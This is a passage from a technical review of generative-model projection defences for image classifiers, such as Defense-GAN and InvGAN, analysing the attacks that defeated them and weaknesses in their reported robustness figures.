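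The numbers in a Gaussian code have a standard deviation of 1, so the attacker could move one of them from its average to a value that only about 1% of codes exceed. The decoder would then produce a clean image of something else. Unlike a search, which compares its images with the input at every step, an encoder used alone does not check the result against the input.

Finding the perturbation is also easy. The encoder $E$, generator $G$ and classifier $C$ in sequence form one ordinary network, $C(G(E(x)))$. The attacker gets an exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass and can run FGSM or PGD without changes. Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet this way.

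Defense-VAE's white-box results do not seem to come from an attack that computes gradients through the encoder. Li and Ji describe no such attack, and their figures suggest that the attacker knew only the classifier. A true white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box one, but under FGSM on Fashion-MNIST, three of the four classifiers scored higher against the white-box attack than against either black-box attack. One scored 86.9% against the white-box attack and 83.7% and 77.0% against the black-box attacks. The reported 79% average under white-box attacks on that dataset is therefore evidence of how well the defence cleans up attacks on an undefended classifier, and is only weak evidence about attacks on the defence itself.

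Lin and colleagues did attack the whole pipeline, in two ways. The first, reparameterisation, takes gradients through the encoder and generator as if no descent followed. The second, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence forwards and uses a simple substitute for it when computing gradients. InvGAN's accuracies were:

| Attack | Target | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
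| FGSM | classifier only | 78% | 28% |
| Reparameterisation | whole pipeline | 92% | 49% |
| BPDA | whole pipeline | 87% | 71% |

Both attacks on the pipeline did less damage than a single gradient step on the classifier. Unless they used smaller perturbations, they were weak, and 87% is not a reliable estimate of accuracy under a good attack. The paper gives no BPDA accuracies for CIFAR-10 and CelebA because the attack covered the images in intense noise. Lin and colleagues conclude from this that small perturbations hardly affect InvGAN, but a badly tuned attack would produce the same noise.

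Starting only from the encoder's code also leaves the descent vulnerable to the encoder's mistakes. In the parabola example, an encoder that returned −0.5 would send the descent to the wrong arm, and extra steps would not correct this. An attacker who fools the encoder that badly therefore defeats the descent too. Lin and colleagues always used one start, but a defender could guard against this by running nine random starts alongside the encoder's and keeping the image closest to the input. On the TITAN X timings, that would add about a quarter to the time needed for a single image.

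## Why the exact nearest image can still get the wrong label

Even if better encoders and faster hardware let the defence always find and classify the image in the generator's range closest to the input, some labels would still be wrong. The range can include images unlike any legitimate one and omit legitimate ones. It can also include images that look like one digit but that the classifier labels as another.

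### A connected range joins separate classes

Defense-GAN draws its codes from a single Gaussian, which covers the whole code space without gaps. Its generator is continuous, so a small change to the code makes a small change to the image. Along a straight line from a code that produces a 4 to one that produces a 9, the image gradually changes from a 4 into a 9, and every image on the way is in the generator's range. If legitimate 4s and 9s form separate groups, some of the images in between are not legitimate, and training can change how those images look but cannot remove them.

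A small example shows how an exact projection can land on such an image. Let one class be the bottom edge of a unit square and the other the top edge. The range has to be in one piece, so suppose it also includes the right-hand edge. A legitimate image sits at $(0.8,\,0)$, and an attacker moves it up to $(0.8,\,0.4)$. The nearest legitimate image is still the original, 0.4 away, but the nearest image in the range is $(1,\,0.4)$, only 0.2 away. The classifier must switch labels somewhere along the right-hand edge, but it had no training images there, so the training data do not determine where it switches, and $(1,\,0.4)$ could get either label. More steps and restarts would not help, because $(1,\,0.4)$ is already the nearest image in the range.

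Jang and colleagues state the problem in terms of probability density. In their model, an image is a point on its class's piece of the data manifold plus random noise. For a threshold $\lambda$, they consider the region where the density is at least $\lambda$. In their first theorem, they prove that if the classes lie far enough apart compared with the noise, there is a threshold at which this region contains the whole data manifold and each of its connected pieces contains at most one class.

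According to the second theorem, if a continuous generator draws its codes from a mixture with fewer Gaussians than the data have classes, its high-density region at that threshold cannot have the same number of pieces as the data's. Some images therefore have a density above the threshold under the generator but below it under the data. Defense-GAN's digit generator meets the condition because it uses one Gaussian for ten classes.

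However, the proof of the second theorem has a gap, because it assumes that the generator maps the high-density region of codes exactly onto the high-density region of images. A generator also changes the density by stretching some parts of the code space more than others. Suppose the code and the image are single numbers, and let $G$ multiply codes between −0.1 and 0.1 by 30 and shift all other codes outwards by 2.9. With standard normal codes, the density of the output is about 0.40 just outside the interval from −3 to 3 and about 0.013 inside it. At a density threshold of 0.1, the high-density region of images is therefore split into two separate pieces, even though the codes come from a single Gaussian.

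This matters less for Defense-GAN than for the theorem, because Defense-GAN's objective measures only distance. The numbers between −3 and 3 are still in the range, however improbable they are. Even if a generator produces an in-between image only once in a million random draws, an exact search will return it whenever it is the closest image to the input.

### One cluster of codes per class

Jang and colleagues' remedy is to give the codes one Gaussian per class and train each Gaussian only on images of its own class. They call such a generator class-aware. Separate Gaussians would not be enough on their own, since every Gaussian gives some probability to every code, and the generator still turns the codes between clusters into images. The search therefore has to stay near the clusters. It runs once for each class $i$, starts from a code drawn from that class's Gaussian, and minimises

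$$d(G(z),x) + \alpha\,\big(M_i - p_i(z)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the images, $p_i$ is the density of the class's Gaussian, $M_i$ is its highest value, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The defence keeps whichever result is closest to the input.

The penalty was also necessary because the experiments used Real NVP, a reversible generator whose codes are as long as its images. Every possible image has exactly one code, so the generator can produce any image, and only the penalty separates likely images from unlikely ones.

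Jang and colleagues tested the idea on three sets of points in the plane: two interlocking half-moons, three spiral arms and two concentric circles. They trained one generator with class labels and a Gaussian for each class, and another without labels and with one Gaussian fewer. They then took 100 points from each class, moved each one by 0.2 at right angles to its curve, once in each direction, and measured how far the projection ended up from the original point:

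| Data | Ordinary generator | Class-aware generator |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With the ordinary generator, projected points were on average at least three times as far from the originals as the attacked points were. The class-aware generator reduced that distance to between 23% and 29% of its previous value, but on the spirals it was still larger than the distance the attack had moved the points.

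Part of this improvement probably comes from the search. The class-aware method had a starting point in every class, whereas the ordinary one apparently had a single random start. Each search took only 100 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, which can move each number in the code by at most about 1, so a search that began in the wrong class often could not have left it. In another test, Jang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of starts and placed them in front of a deliberately overfitted classifier. The class-aware method's decision boundaries looked closer to those from projection onto the true curves, but this comparison was only visual.

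A generator can produce the right number of pieces and still get their shape wrong. On the concentric circles, the class-aware generator produced two separate pieces, but neither closed into a loop. A Gaussian cluster has no hole, and a reversible continuous generator cannot create one, so part of each ring was missing from the high-density region. The result also depended on where the clusters were placed. When Jang and colleagues put the two Gaussians for the half-moons side by side instead of one above the other, class-aware training joined the moons again. They explain this by treating the generator as a gradual flow from codes to data, in which the upper cluster can move straight to the upper moon, but clusters that start side by side get tangled. For ten classes of digits in 784 dimensions, a plot cannot show where to place the clusters.

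All of these experiments used points in the plane, so they show how an exact projection can go wrong, but not how often it does with digits or faces.

### Legitimate images that the range leaves out

The broken rings are an example of poor coverage, where the range misses part of the data. Accuracy on clean images is the most direct sign of this, because no attack is involved:

| Images | Search | Clean accuracy without the search | Clean accuracy with it |
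|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Defense-GAN, 10 starts of 1,600 steps | 96.2% to 99.7% (other classifiers) | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Defense-GAN, 10 starts of 1,600 steps | 74.7% to 93.5% (other classifiers) | 91.3% |
| CelebA | Invert-and-Classify | 97% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defense-GAN, as run by Lin and colleagues | 95% | 44% |

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST figures come from model F trained on original images. Samangouei and colleagues do not give its accuracy without the search, so the table shows the range for their other classifiers. Accuracy evidently drops by almost nothing on digits and perhaps by a few points on clothing. Some of the drop on clothing may be due to slow convergence, since accuracy was still rising, from 88.3% at 800 steps to 91.3% at 1,600. Accuracy drops by 13 points on faces and 51 on CIFAR-10, though an imperfect search contributes to those losses too. Defense-GAN's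 original experiments did not include CIFAR-10, so Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence only on MNIST.

Accuracy under attack is harder to interpret. On Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN's accuracy was only 51% under black-box FGSM with a max-norm budget of 0.3. Samangouei and colleagues blame the size of the noise, and their results at smaller budgets largely support them:

| Max-norm budget | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
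|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 93.1% | 51.3% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows, which suggests that a larger perturbation more often moves a picture closer to the wrong garment. If the generator could not reproduce half of all clothing, accuracy would already be low at a budget of 0.1. A pullover and a coat have similar outlines, so the nearest image may be the wrong one even if the generator can reproduce both perfectly.

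Still, the noise did not destroy all the information about the class. At a budget of 0.3, one classifier scored 77.9% after adversarial training. With the same classifier design, Defense-GAN scored 52.9% when the classifier had trained on reconstructions and 60.8% when it had trained on originals. Adversarial training had an advantage in this comparison because it had used the same kind of attack at the same budget. But the result shows that a network can recognise many garments at this noise level that the projection gets wrong.

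On CelebA, Defense-GAN's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was between 74.7% and 82.1% for four classifiers, which is poor for a two-label task where guessing gets about half right. Poor coverage seems to explain little of the drop in accuracy. Under FGSM, the same defended classifiers scored between 91.4% and 92.6%, only 2 to 4 points below the undefended classifiers on clean images. The defended classifiers should do at least as well on clean faces as on attacked ones, so poor coverage cannot have lowered accuracy by much more than that, and the rest of the drop must come from the stronger attack. These classifiers had trained on reconstructions, which may explain why they lost less accuracy than Invert-and-Classify, which lost 13 points on clean faces.

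Samangouei and colleagues accept that the defence will perform worse on both clean and adversarial images if the GAN is badly trained.

### Adversarial images inside the range

A generator that covered the data perfectly and added nothing to it would still leave one problem, because the classifier can mislabel images in the range. Athalye and colleagues set out to find such images. Their attack, which they call Evaluation A, looks for a code $z$ that minimises

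$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(G(z)),$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\ell$ is low when the classifier mislabels the generated image, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attack begins at the code whose image is closest to $x$, which it finds by gradient descent, and then moves through the code space until the classifier makes a mistake. The result is always an image that the generator can produce.

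This attack does not have to differentiate through the defender's search, the obstacle that Samangouei and colleagues expected to protect their defence. At each step, the gradient passes through the generator and the classifier once, as in ordinary training. Athalye and colleagues ran 50,000 steps per image in less than a minute.

The experiment used a Wasserstein GAN trained on MNIST and a digit classifier with 99.3% accuracy. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 0.0027 per pixel, or a Euclidean length of about 2.1. Without the defence, fooling the same classifier took an average distortion of 0.0019 per pixel, or a length of 1.45. A perfect projection would therefore have made the attacker's change about 46% longer. A change of length 2.1 is equivalent to turning four or five pixels from black to white.

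Even the 46% overstates the gain in robustness. The attacker's image has to be in the generator's range, so its distance from the original includes any gap between the original digit and the range. A generator that reproduced digits badly would increase the average distortion without making the classifier any better.

A perfect projector returns an adversarial image unchanged if the image is already in the generator's range, because its distance from the range is zero. A detector based on reconstruction error would miss it for the same reason. Clean photographs and digits usually have some reconstruction error, so the adversarial image would look more legitimate than the original by this measure. In practice, Defense-GAN resisted these images because its inexact search returned slightly different ones, and defeating it took a modified attack.

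Some of the attacker's images may be ambiguous digits rather than clear ones that the classifier mislabels. The generator's range contains gradual transitions from one digit to another, and changing four or five pixels can close the top of an open 4. But success on every test image at this average distance would be surprising if every image needed a real change of digit.

Analysis by Synthesis avoids this form of the problem because it has no separate classifier. If its VAE for 4s can reproduce an image exactly, the image gets the label 4 unless another VAE fits it about as well. Schott and colleagues attacked the model using gradients, output scores, final labels alone, and images that had fooled other models, as well as an attack designed for its structure. Most of the images that fooled it had moved strongly towards the point where a person would see something between the original digit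 and the predicted one. That is a better kind of failure, but the method did poorly on CIFAR-10 even without an attack.

### Searching for the worst pair of codes

Evaluation A starts from one given image. Jalal and colleagues wanted a limit on the damage that an attack could do to any image. They started from the bound that follows from Invert-and-Classify's rejection threshold $\eta$: if the defence accepts both a clean image and an adversarial version at most $\varepsilon$ away, the two reconstructions, $G(z)$ and $G(z')$, are at most $2\eta+\varepsilon$ apart. The worst case is therefore the solution of

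$$\max_{z,\,z'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)),\,C(G(z'))\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le 2\eta+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the classifier's two outputs differ. Jalal and colleagues call a search for this maximum the overpowered attack.

The attack is overpowered because it gives the attacker more freedom than any real attacker has. Neither image has to be near a real one. The attacker also chooses both codes, and so in effect controls where the defender's gradient descent stops. A small maximum therefore guarantees that Invert-and-Classify is safe even when its descent gets stuck, provided that the stuck result passes the rejection test. A large maximum proves less, because the worst pair may not correspond to any real image or any actual run of the search.

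Finding the exact maximum is as hard as other searches over a neural network, so Jalal and colleagues approximated it by gradient descent. On CelebA, they allowed the two faces in a pair to differ by an average squared difference of about 0.0002 per pixel value, or a Euclidean distance of about 1.6. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs met a looser limit of 0.0005. The classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of those pairs. Many of the faces had features of both genders, and the two faces in a pair often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair or wider eyes.

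Jalal and colleagues report that this attack reduced Invert-and-Classify from 84% accuracy to 0%. However, their appendix states that none of these images changed the label when they went through the complete defence, including the search. They attribute this to the imperfect projection, as Athalye and colleagues did for Defense-GAN. The 0% therefore cannot be a measurement of the working defence. It is hard to derive even if the search is assumed to be perfect, because both faces would then have been returned unchanged and 43% of the valid pairs would have been labelled consistently.

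Some pairs of this kind must exist however good the classifier is. The label has to change somewhere on a straight line from the code of a man's face to the code of a woman's, and two codes on either side of that point can produce arbitrarily similar faces. The connection between classes that can mislead an exact projection therefore also guarantees that such pairs exist for the overpowered attack to find. A classifier can still keep the maximum small by giving the two labels nearly equal probabilities near the point where the label changes.

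### Training the classifier on the pairs

Jalal and colleagues concluded that projection alone was not a good defence and used the pairs as training material. Their method, the Robust Manifold Defense, chooses the classifier's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mu\,\max_{z,\,z'}\mathcal{L}\big(C_\theta(G(z)),C_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,C_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

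The first term penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the two images in a pair, the second is the ordinary loss on $N$ labelled images, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. The two images in a pair can now be up to $2\eta+2\varepsilon$ apart. Nothing rejects an adversarial image here, so it may lie up to $\eta+\varepsilon$ from the range instead of $\eta$, which adds another $\varepsilon$ to the bound.

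This method has an advantage over ordinary adversarial training because the attacker searches over two short codes instead of hundreds of pixels, and the pairs can be unlike any training image. But it needs a good generator. Suppose digits typically lie 4 away from the generator's range and the attacker's budget is 1.5. The two images in a pair can then be up to $2\times4+2\times1.5=11$ apart. Even two digits with no ink in common can be only about 14 apart, and digits that share some ink are closer. The training would therefore include pairs of clearly different digits and penalise the classifier for telling them apart. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that a poor generator could make the classifier too defensive and less robust on real images.

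On CelebA, they kept the search and trained the classifier behind it:

| Attack | Ordinary classifier | With the search | With the search and pair training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Overpowered | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 77% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 0% | 62% | 75% |

The search had lowered accuracy on clean faces by 13 points, and pair training recovered 6 of them. Pair training also raised accuracy under every attack shown except the larger FGSM attack, where accuracy fell by 3 points. The trained classifier scored 97% on clean faces without the search, so the search still lowered its accuracy by 7 points.

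When Jalal and colleagues reran the overpowered attack on the trained classifier, it gave different labels to the two faces in 22% of the pairs, down from 57%. The average divergence between its outputs fell much further, from 2.47 to 0.08. The label still changed between very similar faces, but the classifier was now unsure about both, as expected with a connected range. This would help a system that can decline to answer when the probabilities are close, but not one that always returns the more likely label.

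The MNIST version dropped the search at test time. Its generator, a VAE, only helped to train the classifier, which then took the original pixels as input. This removes the thousands of generator passes per image, but it also means the method is no longer a projection defence.

Jalal and colleagues started with a classifier that had already undergone adversarial training against PGD at a Euclidean budget of 1.5. They generated 50 pairs, took a single gradient step to bring the classifier's outputs on them closer together, and then ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training. They repeated this about ten times. For comparison, they also trained a classifier with TRADES, a form of adversarial training by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019). Robust accuracy on the MNIST test images was:

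| PGD attack | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | With pair training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| Budget 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| Budget 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| Budget 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

At a budget of 1.5, the classifier made fewer than half as many errors as the one trained with TRADES. This is a large effect for about ten gradient steps on 500 pairs, each with a weight of 0.01. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs push the classifier out of a poor local minimum and that later adversarial training takes it to a better one. If so, random changes to the classifier's weights might do the same, but the experiments did not include that comparison. Using too many pairs could make the classifier fit the generator's flaws and do no better than guessing on real digits.

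The results at a budget of 2.5 raise doubts about the whole table. When the budget grew from 1.5 to 2.5, accuracy fell by about 14 points for ordinary adversarial training and about 22 for TRADES, but by only 1 for the new classifier. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs that a defence has made its gradients useless to the attacker without becoming robust, because a much larger budget should let many more attacks succeed. The classifier could also be robust at 2.5, since the pairs may have been more than 1.5 apart, and a change of length 2.5, about six pixels from black to white, leaves most digits readable. A test with a budget large enough to erase any digit would help to decide, because accuracy should then fall to the level of guessing or below, but the table stops at 2.5.

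All four rows also use PGD, which can be unreliable in this setting. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared attacks on three other MNIST classifiers at five Euclidean budgets. The second-best attack, a version of PGD, overstated robust accuracy by 10.1% on average and 50.4% in the worst case, compared with the lowest figure any attack achieved. An error half that size would erase the new classifier's lead over TRADES.

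Athalye and colleagues knew of an early version of this training but did not evaluate it. It is unclear whether anyone has since tested the 96.26% figure with other attacks, although Jalal and colleagues published the trained classifier. Without such tests, the figure is best read as accuracy against PGD with up to 100 steps.

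## Attacks on the search itself

The images from Evaluation A would defeat a perfect projector, but they failed against the real Defense-GAN because its inexact search moved them slightly. In their summary of results, Athalye and colleagues report 0% accuracy for the principle behind Defense-GAN and attribute the actual defence's resistance to imperfections in practice.

This protection was unintended, but to get past it attackers needed an image that would still fool the classifier after the search, which never reproduces its input exactly. The direct approach is to include the search in the gradient calculation.

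### Unrolling the descent

For a given input $x$ and starting code $z_0$, a descent is an ordinary calculation. Chen and colleagues write one step as a function $q_x$ and the whole descent as that function applied over and over:

$$z_L = q_x(q_x(\cdots q_x(z_0))), \qquad q_x(z) = z - \alpha\,\nabla_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2.$$

Unrolling treats these $L$ steps as one very deep network with the generator's weights repeated in every layer. The attacker wants to know how the final code changes when a pixel of $x$ changes. Let $D_t$ be the table of these rates after $t$ steps. It starts at zero, and differentiating one step gives

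$$D_{t+1} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,D_t + 2\alpha\,J(z_t)^\top,$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the squared distance at $z_t$. The last term is the direct effect of the pixels on the current step. The first term carries forward the effect of all earlier steps, multiplied by $I-\alpha H_t$ each time.

Those repeated multiplications can make the gradient unreliable. In the parabola example, the second derivative is $12z^2-6$. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies an earlier effect by about 1.30 near the top of the ridge and 0.35 at the bottom of the right-hand valley. Over twenty steps, the effect grows by a factor of about 190 near the ridge and shrinks to less than a billionth of its size at the bottom of the valley. A real generator has many latent numbers, so some effects can explode while others vanish during the same descent. The resulting gradient may depend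 on peculiarities of one path and be little help in choosing the next change to the image.

Memory grows with the number of steps, because a program that computes gradients backwards normally keeps the intermediate values of every step. Only the winning restart affects the output, so the attacker can ignore the others. If each step stores 50,000 four-byte numbers, a descent of 200 steps needs only 40 megabytes, and one of 20,000 steps needs 4 gigabytes. A generator of large photographs that stores a thousand times as many numbers would need 40 gigabytes even for the 200-step descent. Chen and colleagues considered full unrolling impractical even at 50 steps.

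Samangouei and colleagues unrolled the search for their white-box tests and claimed that its loop makes Defense-GAN resilient to gradient-based attacks. Their classifier A had 99.7% accuracy on MNIST with no attack and no defence. With Defense-GAN, its accuracy was 98.8% under white-box FGSM and 98.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Their own black-box results cast doubt on these figures. The table compares the two kinds of attack on the same defended classifiers, always using FGSM with a max-norm budget of 0.3. The black-box columns cover two substitute networks.

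| Classifier | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 93.1%, 91.4% | 87.9% | 58.6%, 47.9% |
| B | 95.6% | 90.6%, 88.4% | 62.9% | 49.4%, 37.2% |
| C | 98.9% | 93.6%, 92.2% | 89.6% | 52.9%, 48.7% |
| D | 98.0% | 92.7%, 91.6% | 87.5% | 57.8%, 40.1% |

In all sixteen comparisons, the white-box attacker, who knew everything, did less damage than an attacker who knew nothing about the defence and started with 150 images. On Fashion-MNIST the gap reached 47 points. The white-box results therefore show how poorly that attack worked and are little evidence of how strong the defence is.

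The Carlini-Wagner results have a similar problem. That attack penalises large changes but sets no limit on them, and an attacker with no limit can turn a 3 into a perfect 5. It should therefore succeed on practically every image, yet on MNIST it left the four classifiers with 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for a defence whose design deprives attackers of useful gradients without making the classifier robust. They describe three causes. Some defences include an operation that has no derivative, or produce incorrect gradients. Others use random numbers, so the gradient changes from run to run. Others repeat a calculation many times, which can make gradients vanish or explode. They place Defense-GAN in the third group, though its random starting points also cause some variation in the gradient between runs.

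"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" covers nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference, seven of which had obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, only in part.

They suspected that unrolling was the problem because the unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack had fooled Samangouei and colleagues' most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time. They inferred this from the results and did not report measuring the unrolled gradients. The black-box comparison independently supports their suspicion.

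Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack more difficult has no value in itself. If two defences are equally robust, but an attack takes one second against the first and ten seconds against the second, they do not consider the second more robust. They also object to tests that limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps.

That rule is stricter than practical security, where making an attacker do more work can be useful. But Defense-GAN does this poorly, because the work of differentiating through the search and the defender's own work both grow in proportion to $L$. The defender must also repeat the search for every image, including legitimate ones, while an attacker may need only one successful image and can prepare it in advance. With encryption, by contrast, a small amount of work by the user can force an enormous amount on the attacker.

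### BPDA: a substitute for the backward pass

An attacker does not need the exact gradient of the search. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Lin and colleagues also tried on InvGAN, uses a simple substitute for it. Let $g$ be the search, which turns an input into the image it returns, and let $f$ be the classifier. The defence is meant to return an image close to its input, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the simplest substitute is a function that changes nothing. The approximation is then

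$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \ \text{ evaluated at } g(x).$$

The attacker runs the full search on the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and adds that gradient to the current image. The attacker then repeats the process, never passing a gradient through the search's descent steps.

The attacker must still run the actual search on the forward pass, because it produces the image that the classifier will receive. Skipping the search on this pass too would turn the method into an ordinary attack on the undefended classifier. Athalye and colleagues tried using a substitute on both passes against other defences and found it many times less effective, or completely ineffective, as with PixelDefend.

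The gradient is wrong, but it can still be useful. In the earlier example of a flat range with 100 dimensions out of 784, BPDA does not separate the part of a change that runs along the range from the part that projection removes, so if the classifier's gradient points in a random direction, only about

$$\sqrt{100/784} \approx 36\%$$

of each step's length does anything. The remainder adds to the size of the perturbation without moving the projected image. The step still goes uphill, which is why repeating it can work, but the attacker spends some of the budget on nothing.

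BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. Athalye and colleagues report the attack's success rate as 45% in their main text and 50% in the appendix. Both rates are far below those from unrolling, and far below the complete success that seemed likely given the images in the generator's range. In the 2018 award talk for the paper, Nicholas Carlini presented fully breaking Defense-GAN as an open challenge.

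### Aiming at a region instead of a point

Jalal and colleagues met the challenge the following year by again using images inside the generator's range. The images from Evaluation A no longer fooled the classifier after a small shift, so the new attack looked for generated images whose neighbours would also fool it.

For a clean image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attack chooses a code by solving

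$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\mathcal{L}\left(C\left(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right),\,y\right)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784}\le 0.0051.$$

Here $\tau$ is random Gaussian noise. Dividing it by its length and multiplying by $\sigma$ gives noise of Euclidean length $\sigma$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's highest raw score for any wrong label minus its score for the correct one, so it is positive when the classifier makes a mistake. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ means the average over all possible noise.

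This averaging uses expectation over transformation (EOT), a general method for attacking defences that behave randomly. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws several random cases, computes a gradient for each, and follows the average. A change that works in only one random case contributes little. Jalal and colleagues drew 100 noise samples at every step.

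The whole attack proceeds as follows:

1. Find the code whose image is closest to the clean image.
2. Generate the image for the current code and make 100 noisy copies of it.
3. Pass the copies through the classifier and add up their losses.
4. Change the code to raise the total, while a second variable adjusts the penalty for straying too far from the clean image.
5. Repeat, then start again from the same code with new noise, and keep the code with the highest average loss.

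The attack loop does not run the defender's search, so it avoids both the unrolled gradient and the repeated forward searches of BPDA. It uses noise in place of the search's errors. If the classifier mislabels most images at a distance of about $\sigma$ from $G(z)$, it matters much less which of them the search returns.

The imitation is crude. Random noise points in every direction, whereas the search always returns an image from the generator's range, so its real errors run along that range. Those errors also vary in size from image to image. Jalal and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting $\sigma$. They attacked the defence on the MNIST test set at two settings:

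| Steps, $L$ | Starts, $R$ | Noise length, $\sigma$ | Defence's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 200 | 10 | six values from 1 to 3.5 | 5% |

The first row uses the same search settings as the BPDA attack, so the drop from 55% to 3% comes from a better attack. The second row uses Defense-GAN's recommended settings. A short search gives more varied results, so Jalal and colleagues had to try larger amounts of noise for each image to cover them. Spread evenly, a noise length of 0.5 is about 0.018 per pixel, and a length of 3.5 is 0.125 per pixel.

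These results explain the original puzzle. A rough search protected the classifier from fragile adversarial images, but it was only slightly harder to defeat once the attacker accounted for its roughness. A defender could make the search even rougher, but the measurements at 25 steps suggest that this would also reduce accuracy on clean images.

Some of the attacks behind the 5% figure may have succeeded by luck. Defense-GAN draws new starting points each time, so the same adversarial image may fool it once and fail the next time. Against other randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the defence ten times out of ten. Jalal and colleagues describe no such test for Defense-GAN, and trying six amounts of noise per image gives an attack more chances to succeed by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the successes when accuracy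 is this low, but accuracy under the stricter test could be above 5%.

### How large the changes were

As a plain Euclidean length, the attacker's budget was

$$0.0051 \times 784 \approx 4.0.$$

The attacker could therefore change an image by a length of 4.0, equivalent to turning 16 pixels from black to white or changing every pixel by 0.14. Jalal and colleagues used smaller budgets, 1.5 and 2.5, to test their own trained classifier in the same paper.

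The 3% and 5% results therefore cannot show how Defense-GAN would do at a budget of 1.5. In Evaluation A, a perfect projector raised the average change needed to fool the classifier from 1.45 to 2.1, which suggests that many digits might still be classified correctly at that budget, perhaps somewhat more than with no defence. Changing sixteen pixels can also alter the shape of some digits, so some of the errors at a budget of 4.0 may come from images that a person would also find ambiguous.

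The two groups disagree about what 0.0051 means. Athalye and colleagues describe it as the maximum distortion among their successful attacks. Jalal and colleagues say in a footnote that it was the average, and that they used this average as their maximum. The later attack did much more damage, but neither reading suggests that it did so by making larger changes, since its limit was tighter if the footnote is right and the same if it is wrong.

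### Recovering the gradient from the end of the path

Chen and colleagues returned to the gradient that BPDA approximates crudely. Their method, presented at ICML in 2020, treats the search as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point step by step, with the input image as one of the rule's settings. They call it the inversion attack, but "trajectory attack" is a clearer name here because every defence of this kind inverts a generator.

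The method exploits the way early steps lose their influence. Once a descent has settled in a valley, its final code depends on the shape of the valley and hardly at all on the route taken there. The exact rate of change at the minimum is

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x} = 2H^{-1}J(z^*)^\top,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $z^*$. In the parabola example, this works out at 0.154 for the first pixel and 0.388 for the second. Raising the second pixel by 0.1 would move the code by about 0.039. The formula needs no unrolling, but solving it means inverting $H$ after every change to the image, which takes a lot of computation when the code is long.

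The trajectory attack gets a similar result from a few steps. It first runs the search to its end. Then it takes five steps uphill, away from the final code, and five steps back down. Only the steps back down enter the gradient calculation. In the right-hand valley of the parabola, each step at a size of 0.05 leaves 35% of the remaining error in the gradient, so after five steps the answer is within

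$$0.352^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

of the exact one.

Five steps are not always enough. In the earlier calculation with a linear generator, each step left 90% of the error in a strong direction and 99.9% in a weak one, so five steps would recover 41% of the gradient in the strong direction and only 0.5% in the weak one. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by testing step sizes and choosing the largest one that still lets the descent return to where it was. They prove that the result approximates the true gradient if the search has reached a minimum and the climb has not gone too far. Each step back adds more terms of a series to the approximation. An attacker can check only approximately whether the search has reached a minimum, for the same reasons as a defender.

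The attack uses this gradient to minimise an objective like that of Carlini and Wagner. It runs once from the clean image and once from an adversarial image in the generator's range, similar to those of Evaluation A, and keeps the smaller of the two successful changes. To save time, the search starts from codes supplied by an encoder. Chen and colleagues do not take the gradient from the encoder, because the encoder's codes are less accurate than those the search finds.

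They tested the attack on two-class problems, with the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST and aeroplanes and horses from CIFAR-10. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, which doubles every Euclidean length. The following table halves their MNIST figures to match the scale used elsewhere:

| Defence | Numbers in the code | Average change, trajectory attack | Average change, BPDA-type attack |
|---|---|---|---|
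| Defense-GAN | 8 | 2.88 | 5.80 |
| Defense-GAN | 16 | 2.82 | 4.62 |
| Defense-GAN | 32 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| Analysis by Synthesis | 8 | 2.43 | 3.08 |
| Analysis by Synthesis | 16 | 2.07 | 2.83 |
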